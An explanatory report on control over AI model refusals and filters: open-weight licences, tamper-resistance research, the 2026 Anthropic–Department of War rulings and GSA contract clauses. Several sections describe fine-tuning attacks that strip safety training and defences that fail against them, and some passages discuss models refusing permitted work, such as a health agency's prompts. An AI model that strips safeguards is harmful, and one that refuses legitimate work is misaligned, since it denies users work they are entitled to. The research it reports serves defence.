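Contracts are hard to enforce against people further along the chain because, as Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Suppose a medical software firm downloads an older Gemma model, fine-tunes it for pharmacists and uploads the result under an MIT licence. The firm has broken Google's terms, and Google could sue it. But a hospital that downloads the firm's version has made no agreement with Google. Google tries to bind such users by stating that anyone who uses Gemma or a derivative accepts its terms, wherever they got the model, but it would be hard to persuade a court that the hospital had accepted terms it never saw.

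The US law against breaking digital locks probably won't help the developer either. Nobody has to break a lock to download a file that the developer offers to everyone, and the Copyright Office has taken the position that bypassing a model's guardrails, or removing them by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under that law.

Developers may also hesitate to sue even where they have a case. Many trained their models on material scraped from websites whose terms forbade it. If a developer won a ruling in favour of strict terms of use, website owners could cite that ruling against the developer.

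### Finding a breach and doing something about it

A developer has to discover a breach before it can enforce the licence. According to Google's *Gemma 4* launch announcement, people have downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google can inspect the variants people publish, but it receives no data from a copy running inside a hospital.

If someone offers a modified model as an online service, outsiders can at least query it. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for image generators that relies on such queries. An auditor requests several images from the same prompt and estimates a geometric property of each one, roughly the number of independent directions in which the model could vary it. The auditor then uses the spread of these estimates as a signature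 to compare with that of the original model.

The team tried this on five adaptations of a base model and five unrelated models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.855 at telling the base model and its adaptations from unrelated models, and 1.000 at telling the unmodified model from the adapted ones. These are good results for a method that works without access to the weights, but ten models is a small sample, and the team assumed that whoever adapted the model used a standard training method and didn't try to evade the test. The test also shows only that someone changed the model, not whether the change broke the licence.

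If Meta or Google does find a breach, it can terminate the licence and require the user to delete the model, but it has no way to check that the user has done so. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but this has little effect on a file stored on a machine it can't access. Damages would be hard to calculate because the developer gave the model away for free.

The website that hosts a model can act faster than a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited one component's custom licence, which prohibited political uses. A takedown stops new downloads from that site, but it does not remove existing copies, and somebody can upload the model elsewhere.

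Versions of open models with their refusals removed circulate online, and some are sold. A licence is unlikely to deter the people who release them, but a hospital's lawyers will probably insist on complying with one even if they doubt that a court would enforce it. Licence terms therefore work mainly on organisations that are already fairly careful. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should prohibit harmful uses directly rather than rely on private licence terms.

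### How licence terms get lost

Licence restrictions often don't reach the careful organisations that would follow them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of "parent" models with those of the "children" derived from them. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 such pairs, usually towards fewer restrictions. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence from its parent, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

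Licence restrictions disappear far more often when developers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, permissive terms replaced restrictive ones. Licences written specifically for AI, such as Llama's and the RAILs, survived in only 0.4% of cases.

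*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group with a different sample, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. For example, the code-writing model StarCoder has a licence that restricts how it can be used. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped its terms.

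These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. Both studies compare licence labels, and an application's label mainly describes its own code. If the application only contains instructions for fetching StarCoder from Hugging Face, its developer may not have passed on the model and may not have to give anyone a copy of the licence. Either way, a hospital that installs an application labelled "MIT" sees no sign that the model inside might come with a ban on medical decision-making, which some AI-specific licences contain. Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance to add a contract or approve each download, because a label alone won't ensure it.

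### What model cards leave out

A hospital could learn things from a model card, the documentation that accompanies a model, that the licence doesn't cover, such as whether anyone has tested the model's refusals since it was last fine-tuned. But cards also become less detailed as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's card was, on average, about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

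Chae and colleagues argue that even popular models' model cards don't give later developers what they need. Of the 500 models they examined, 498 had a card and 376 had some safety-specific content. Much of that content was general warnings that the model "may generate harmful content", with no details of what the developer had tested, how the model had failed or what kind of prompting had caused the failure. The number of downloads didn't predict how much safety information a card contained.

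Model cards also rarely disclose which other models were used in training. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, or have another model grade its answers, and it can learn to refuse certain requests that way. If a hospital's model won't discuss gentamicin, it may have learned that refusal from a model the documentation doesn't name.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card covering a model's ancestry, the source of its safety training and its observed behaviour under realistic misuse. They would also rewrite Apache 2.0 for AI models and attach a usage policy to it. They accept that developers might report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting sites. Nobody has yet shown that better documentation reduces misuse, as they acknowledge, but it would still help a well-meaning customer. For the hospital, the most useful entry would be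 safety test results from before and after each modification. The EU's AI Act won't necessarily require those results, because it exempts providers of many openly licensed models from documenting them for later developers.

### Protection built into the weights

A developer can also try to make the weights themselves difficult to misuse, which doesn't depend on anyone reading a licence or a card. One approach is tamper-resistant training. The developer repeatedly plays the attacker during training: it copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how unsafe the copy becomes. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for weights *θ* that minimise

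*S*(*A*(*θ*)) + *λC*(*θ*),

where *A*(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack, *S* measures how unsafe that attacked model is, *C* measures how much ordinary ability the original has lost, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

This method is weak because the developer has to choose the simulated attacks in advance, while a real attacker can choose a different one. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where each step is a small update to the weights. Qi and colleagues re-examined defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) looks at why such defences weaken when the attacker continues training. Henderson worked on an early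 version of the idea, and he and Lemley accept that an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the weights can always break the safeguards. The realistic aim is to make breaking them require substantial resources.

Researchers have tested defences against different attacks and measured success differently, so it has been hard to tell which ones work. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. The attacks include both deliberate sabotage and ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safety unintentionally, so the benchmark is relevant even to a hospital that doesn't want to remove a model's safeguards.

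The other approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, first flagging documents by keyword and then checking those with a trained classifier. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences added after training could withstand. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

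This is stronger evidence than there is for tamper-resistant training, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine could regain some of what the filter removed. An attack of 10,000 steps may also be quick and cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

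Filtering the training data also protects only against misuse of the knowledge it removes, not against bad behaviour in general. A model without detailed knowledge of how to enhance a virus is still useful to nearly everyone. But a pharmacist's assistant needs to know toxic doses to warn about an overdose, and the same facts could help someone plan one. For questions like these, the hospital still has to rely on refusals and safety filters.

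Customers usually can't find out how well a particular open model would resist tampering. Most developers of leading open-weight models leave tampering tests out of their technical reports. *Open Technical Problems* identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only such model whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harm before release. A hospital that wants to know how its own fine-tuning has changed a model's refusals will usually have to run the tests itself.

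## How have US military contracts divided control over refusals and filters?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can ignore most of its vendor's wishes. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to get similar freedom with closed models by changing its contracts. OpenAI and Google accepted versions of the new terms. Anthropic did not, and its dispute with the department led to two court rulings on how much control a vendor can keep.

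### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department of War contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It applied only to the department, and civilian agencies have their own contract clause, covered in the next section.

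An any-lawful-use clause overrides the vendor's usage policy and gives the department the residual right to decide about any legal use that nobody foresaw at signing. But the clause does not change the model's weights, so a model the vendor trained to refuse to choose bombing targets will probably still refuse after the contract permits the request. The department would then need the vendor's help or a different model.

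The department had been making this demand of Anthropic since autumn 2025, when the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted the same freedom for its contractors and subcontractors.

### Who controlled what on Claude Gov

From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California court's order, described Claude Gov's safeguards, and the government did not dispute the main facts.

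Anthropic's most important safeguard was the model's training. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the other ruling in the dispute, says that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to weigh helpfulness against harm more generally. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that the department could retrain Claude Gov on its own. If the department disliked a refusal, it could tell Anthropic, which could train a different model.

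Claude Gov also had a monitoring hook that recorded risk scores for prompts. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the hook could not block a request or change an answer, unlike the filters on commercial Claude models. If an analyst asked Claude Gov for something alarming, the only obstacle from Anthropic would therefore have been a possible refusal by the model. The order does not identify who, if anyone, reads the scores.

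Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no software that could enforce the policy, and it could not see what the department typed, so it would not have known about a breach unless someone told it.

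Anthropic also could not switch off Claude Gov the way it switched off Fable 5. Anthropic's role ended once it supplied the model to the department or a main contractor. The installed model then stayed unchanged until somebody replaced it with a newly trained one. The department and its cloud providers tested each replacement themselves before approving it, using prompts that imitated real tasks.

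Anthropic thus had a contractual right to forbid certain uses but no technical means of preventing them. Its technical control came from training the next version, which the department could reject but not alter.

### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

During the negotiations, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

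Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly because it considered Claude not reliable enough. In the D.C. Circuit's example of such warfare, Claude would identify an object as a military target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike without human involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department by email that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He wrote that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

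Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because it believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. An any-lawful-use clause protects against neither problem, since the new kinds of surveillance may be legal and the excess collection would be accidental.

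These objections are not equally good reasons for a vendor to keep control. Tests can measure reliability, and the case for a ban should weaken as models improve. Anthropic knows its model best, but the department knows more about weapons, so ideally they would test it together. How much surveillance a government may carry out is a political question, and it is less obvious why a company should answer it. Anthropic's best reply is that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they think wrong, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

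### The government's case against a vendor veto

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who handled the negotiations, later wrote that Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto" by restricting the military beyond what the law requires.

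The argument has some force, because a commander would want to know before an operation begins whether the software will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of a critical system leaves the military uncertain about what it can plan to do if it reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer is a fellow of the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government, but one can accept this point without sharing his politics.

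Two episodes made the department more worried. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. This would be a poor arrangement in the middle of a battle. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

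However, "veto" overstates Anthropic's power. It had no access to the model, so it could not have halted an operation. It could have complained, sued for breach of contract or declined to supply the next version, but any of these would have come too late to affect that operation.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The department's chief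 information officer then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline. The agreement permits use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its "safety stack", meaning the filters and other protections around its models. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved.

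OpenAI published some of the contract's wording. The extracts bar the department from letting the models direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, and an amendment a few days later ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The published wording deals mainly with permitted uses. The phrase "full discretion" comes from OpenAI's announcement, so outsiders must rely on the company's account of how much control over filters the contract gives it.

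If OpenAI's description is accurate, it gave up most of the contractual control that Anthropic insisted on, but kept more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. For example, it could tighten a filter while the department was using the model. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was a rival who had just lost the customer, but OpenAI's filters do have difficulty telling whether a court has approved a search of a million phone records, because they check only the request, which looks much the same either way.

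Google's terms are publicly known only through press reports. According to these, Google agreed in spring 2026 to let the department use its models for any lawful government purpose, including classified work, and to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The reported wording discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Google's engineers would still make the changes, but the government would decide when. It is unclear whether this duty covers retraining the models to change what they refuse, or whether Google could decline a request it thought dangerous.

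| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in a loosened usage policy; no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Any lawful government purpose |
| Trained refusals | Anthropic sets them in each new version | OpenAI sets them | Google sets them; possible duty to change them on request |
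| Filters | None from Anthropic that can block a request | OpenAI controls them | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Monitoring | Software records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI says that its cleared staff are involved | Unclear |
| Source of the terms | Court record | OpenAI's announcement and contract extracts | Press reports |

The department therefore excluded a vendor that had no control over its installed models and accepted one that, by its own account, can change its protections at any time. This choice is hard to explain by a fear of sabotage and makes more sense if the department mainly objected to a company writing limits on lawful military action into a contract.

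### The California ruling

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin ruled first, on 27 August 2026. The law before her, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. In its 2012 instructions, the department described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

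The government changed its account of the danger during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, and that its access to models already in use was not the department's real concern.

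Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. At a July hearing, its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. But that argument would apply to every vendor's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

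Testing probably works better for some behaviours than others. Testers will soon find out if Claude refuses to plan a cyberattack, but they could easily miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual combination of circumstances, and combat produces many unusual circumstances. The department's worry was therefore not absurd, but it had little to do with Anthropic in particular, and changing vendors would not remove it.

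Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked with Anthropic under similar restrictions for about two years and granted it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

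This is persuasive evidence that the department did not see Anthropic as a saboteur. It is less conclusive about whether the criticism or the refusal caused the punishment, because the two came together. Hegseth made his threat at a private meeting and tied it to the contract term. But the government argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the department, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have saved the company.

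Lin also found that the government gave Anthropic no proper chance to respond before acting, and that nothing in the record showed Hegseth had considered milder measures, as the law required. She found no basis in statute for his ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers did not defend. But she left the department free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way and choose another vendor.

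### The Washington ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

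Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic met this definition because of how it makes Claude safe. The company admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the government's briefs repeatedly cited a health agency whose prompts the commercial version had refused. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's motives were noble, but held that the definition depends on what a company does, not why it does it.

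Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no access to an installed model, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour again in each new version. The department could avoid the new training only by keeping the old model, and it could not rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", in the opinion's words as quoted in Bot Mutiny. This is a fair point, because AI models improve so quickly that a customer will need next year's model, and the vendor therefore has considerable power even without access to today's.

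Katsas was most concerned that a model might fail in the middle of an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The dispute over the January operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed, and the majority thought that Hegseth could respond with "a clean break" without first examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

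Katsas and Anthropic both worried about unreliable models, but Katsas feared one that refuses when it should act, while Anthropic feared one that attacks the wrong target. Retraining Claude to refuse less would reduce the first risk but might increase the second. The majority did not try to decide which risk was worse. It wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must balance such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

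On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It also rejected the complaint about notice. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth had considered the company's response before confirming his decision in June, so an earlier opportunity to respond would probably not have changed the outcome.

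The majority's reasoning could apply to other major vendors, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, and each new version can refuse different ones. OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack also seems to fit the majority's reading, because OpenAI can use it to stop a model from doing what a government user asks. Accepting an any-lawful-use clause would not change this. The ruling does not require the department to exclude such vendors, and the law still requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But if judges defer to him on those findings, whether a vendor avoids exclusion depends largely on staying on good terms with the department.

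### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding an unwanted function, so she thought it should cover only acts that are likewise intentionally subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had openly told the department what it would not allow, and she did not believe Congress had meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

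She also argued that, under the majority's reading, the vendor that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat itself. This matters for safety filters as well as usage policies, because a vendor asked to switch off a filter it thought necessary would know what had happened to Anthropic for refusing the department.

Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in a database of court cases, wrongly reports that Henderson argued in her dissent that Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She argued that it did not.

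The wording of the law gives some support to both sides. "Maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, which suggests that the others need no malice, and "any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary". But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate shaping of how a product works, it covers most of what software companies do, and the more specific words before it add little. Henderson's reading gives those words a purpose. It would also leave the department an adequate remedy, buying from someone else. The department answers that this would not keep Claude out of its contractors' systems.

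The judges had differed at the hearing in May. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points are reasonable, but they also apply to other current AI models, including OpenAI's and Google's.

### How both rulings can stand

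The two courts reviewed different actions under different laws. Anthropic pointed out in its appeal brief that the designations rested on separate statutes, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under the 2018 Act. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A supplier who might "manipulate" a product is not necessarily an adversary who might "subvert" one.

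The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Both courts looked at the same officials over the same few weeks, but Lin found retaliation where the D.C. Circuit found a disagreement over a contract. This is partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and imposed penalties far beyond the department's own purchases. The D.C. Circuit was judging a formal exclusion from the department's supply chain. Its rulings do not bind courts in California. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier temporary order is before the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

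The remaining restrictions are narrower than the original ban but still serious for Anthropic. Lin's ruling removed the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company outside their work for the department. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains, so neither the department nor its contractors can use Claude for the department's work. An aircraft manufacturer could presumably still use Claude to design a passenger jet, but would have to keep it out of the systems it builds for the Air Force.

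On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. The case was still open in mid-November.

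While the ruling stands, vendors that sell to the department have a strong reason to settle questions about refusals before signing. A vendor could list the kinds of requests its model will decline, let the department test them, and agree to give notice when a new version will refuse something the old one did not. This would address the fear of hidden restrictions while keeping the restrictions in place, but it would not protect a vendor from a Secretary who objects to restrictions that have been fully disclosed.

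## What do procurement rules and AI laws say about modified models?

Hegseth's memorandum did not cover civilian agencies, which buy much of their technology through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) sets up. In 2026 GSA published three versions of a standard clause for AI purchases, numbered 552.239-7001. The first would have stopped vendors from enforcing many of their own restrictions on government users, but the version now in force is much milder.

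The clause matters only to companies that sell to the US government through GSA. The European Union's AI Act applies more widely and can make a customer legally responsible for a model it has modified, regardless of its contract with the vendor.

### The March draft and refusals

GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused to produce an answer or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". However, the draft explicitly exempted vendors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply.

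Suppose the hospital with the gentamicin question belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs and had bought its model on these terms. If a safety filter or a cautious instruction in the vendor's system prompt was blocking the question, the vendor would have had to let it through, unless a law required the block. But if the refusal came from the model's training, the vendor could have left the model unchanged, and the pharmacists would still have had no answer.

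The draft did not define "discretionary". A vendor that blocks questions about nerve agents mostly does so by choice, so the draft seems to have covered that filter too. In *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn warned of this kind of tension between the government's proposed rights and standard safety controls.

The exception for weights would also have given vendors that wanted to keep a restriction a reason to train it into the model, where the clause required no change, instead of putting it in a filter. This would have been worse for agencies, since a vendor can adjust a filter for one customer much more easily than it can retrain a model.

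Many agencies buy AI from a reseller, and the draft made the reseller responsible for the vendor's compliance. A reseller could therefore have been in breach because of a filter it could not change. But the draft let the parties to an individual order agree to revise the terms on refusals, so a vendor with enough bargaining power might have avoided them.

### Owning a fine-tuned model without having a copy

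The March draft also gave the government ownership of "Custom Developments", which included any changes to a model from fine-tuning it for the government. The vendor kept the base model but could not use the fine-tuned version for anyone else without written permission.

This right would not necessarily have given the government a usable model. When the contract ended, the vendor had to delete the custom developments and certify that it had done so, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. The draft required tools for exporting government data, such as conversations and uploaded documents, but the export provision did not mention fine-tuned weights. The veterans' hospital could therefore have owned a model trained on its pharmacy records and still lost it when the contract ended. Asking for the weights might not have helped much, because the hospital would still have needed the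 vendor's base model to run any weights that fine-tuning had added.

### What GSA changed in June

Industry disliked the first draft, and GSA published a heavily revised one on 17 June. The revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), was open for comment until 3 August. It applied only where a large language model would process government data, and it excluded models embedded in common products such as word processors.

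The revised clause dropped both the bar on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The government could use the model only for the purposes set out in the contract or order, and only with its commercially available features. The veterans' hospital would have got the same filter settings as other customers and could not have demanded special ones. Contractors still had to assign custom developments to the government, but Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that they did not have to disclose model weights or other trade secrets.

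GSA's June draft made one part of the clause stricter. It required contractors to ensure compliance with a set of "unbiased AI principles", whereas the March draft had asked them to make "commercial efforts" to follow them. It prohibited manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogma", and listed fine-tuning and system prompts among the ways a contractor might do this. An official who objected to a refusal on a politically sensitive subject could have called it ideological manipulation, and the vendor might then have had to retrain the model, which the March draft never required.

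Jenner & Block advised contractors to keep a record of government questions that commercial models declined to answer. If an agency later accused them of breaking the rules, contractors could use the record to show what the technology could and could not do. The firm also noted that GSA had removed the option to revise key terms for each order.

### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the text is a "class deviation" from GSA's regulations, so it operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or puts it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

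| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Barred, but with no duty to retrain | Bar removed | No reported return of the bar |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes in the contract or order | No reported return to any lawful purpose |
| Fine-tuned versions | Government owns them | Government owns them | Contractor must delete them at the end; government probably still owns them |
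| Conflicting vendor terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within seven days of identifying the change | Same, with some leeway in emergencies | Within seven days of identifying the change |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |

The sentence about refusals is almost certainly not in the final text. GSA had deleted it by June, and neither Will nor the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, mentions its return among the changes. Neither is likely to have missed that, since the sentence was among the most contentious parts of the first draft.

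The evidence on ownership is less direct. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) quotes the final clause's deletion rule, which covers custom developments and expressly includes "fine-tuned model weights". GSA therefore kept custom developments as a category, along with the duty to delete them. Both drafts gave custom developments to the government, so it probably still owns them, but the deletion rule does not prove that. An agency that pays for fine-tuning should settle ownership in its order and ask for a copy of the weights or continued hosting at the same time.

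The final clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. This matters less than it would have in March, when a usage policy that forbids surveillance, for example, would have conflicted with a licence for any lawful purpose. Without that licence, there may be no conflict, and the vendor's ban can stand. The clause is more likely to override vendors' data terms. Both drafts limited human access to government data, so a vendor that normally lets its staff read suspicious prompts might have to stop doing so for a government customer.

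### Notice, testing and suspension

A contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the model less truthful or capable. The contractor must describe the change and its purpose, explain how it evaluated the change, and report any harm it found. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may have been using the weaker model for some time before it is notified.

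The notice rule mainly covers changes that make a model less restricted. The Department of War complained about the opposite kind of change, where a new version of Claude might refuse something the old one had done. Under the GSA clause, a contractor would have to report a new refusal only if it counted as a decline in performance. It is reasonable to count it as one when a pharmacist can no longer get an answer about gentamicin, but a vendor might disagree.

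Agencies can look for such changes themselves. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to offer access to the old and new versions together, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. A private hospital would want to negotiate a similar overlap. The government can also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it. If a third party controls the model's retirement, however, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

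An agency that dislikes the test results can suspend use of the model at any time. It cannot edit the model itself, but a vendor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to make the changes the agency wants. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the final clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor, but strikes a better balance than the earlier drafts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what counts as ideological.

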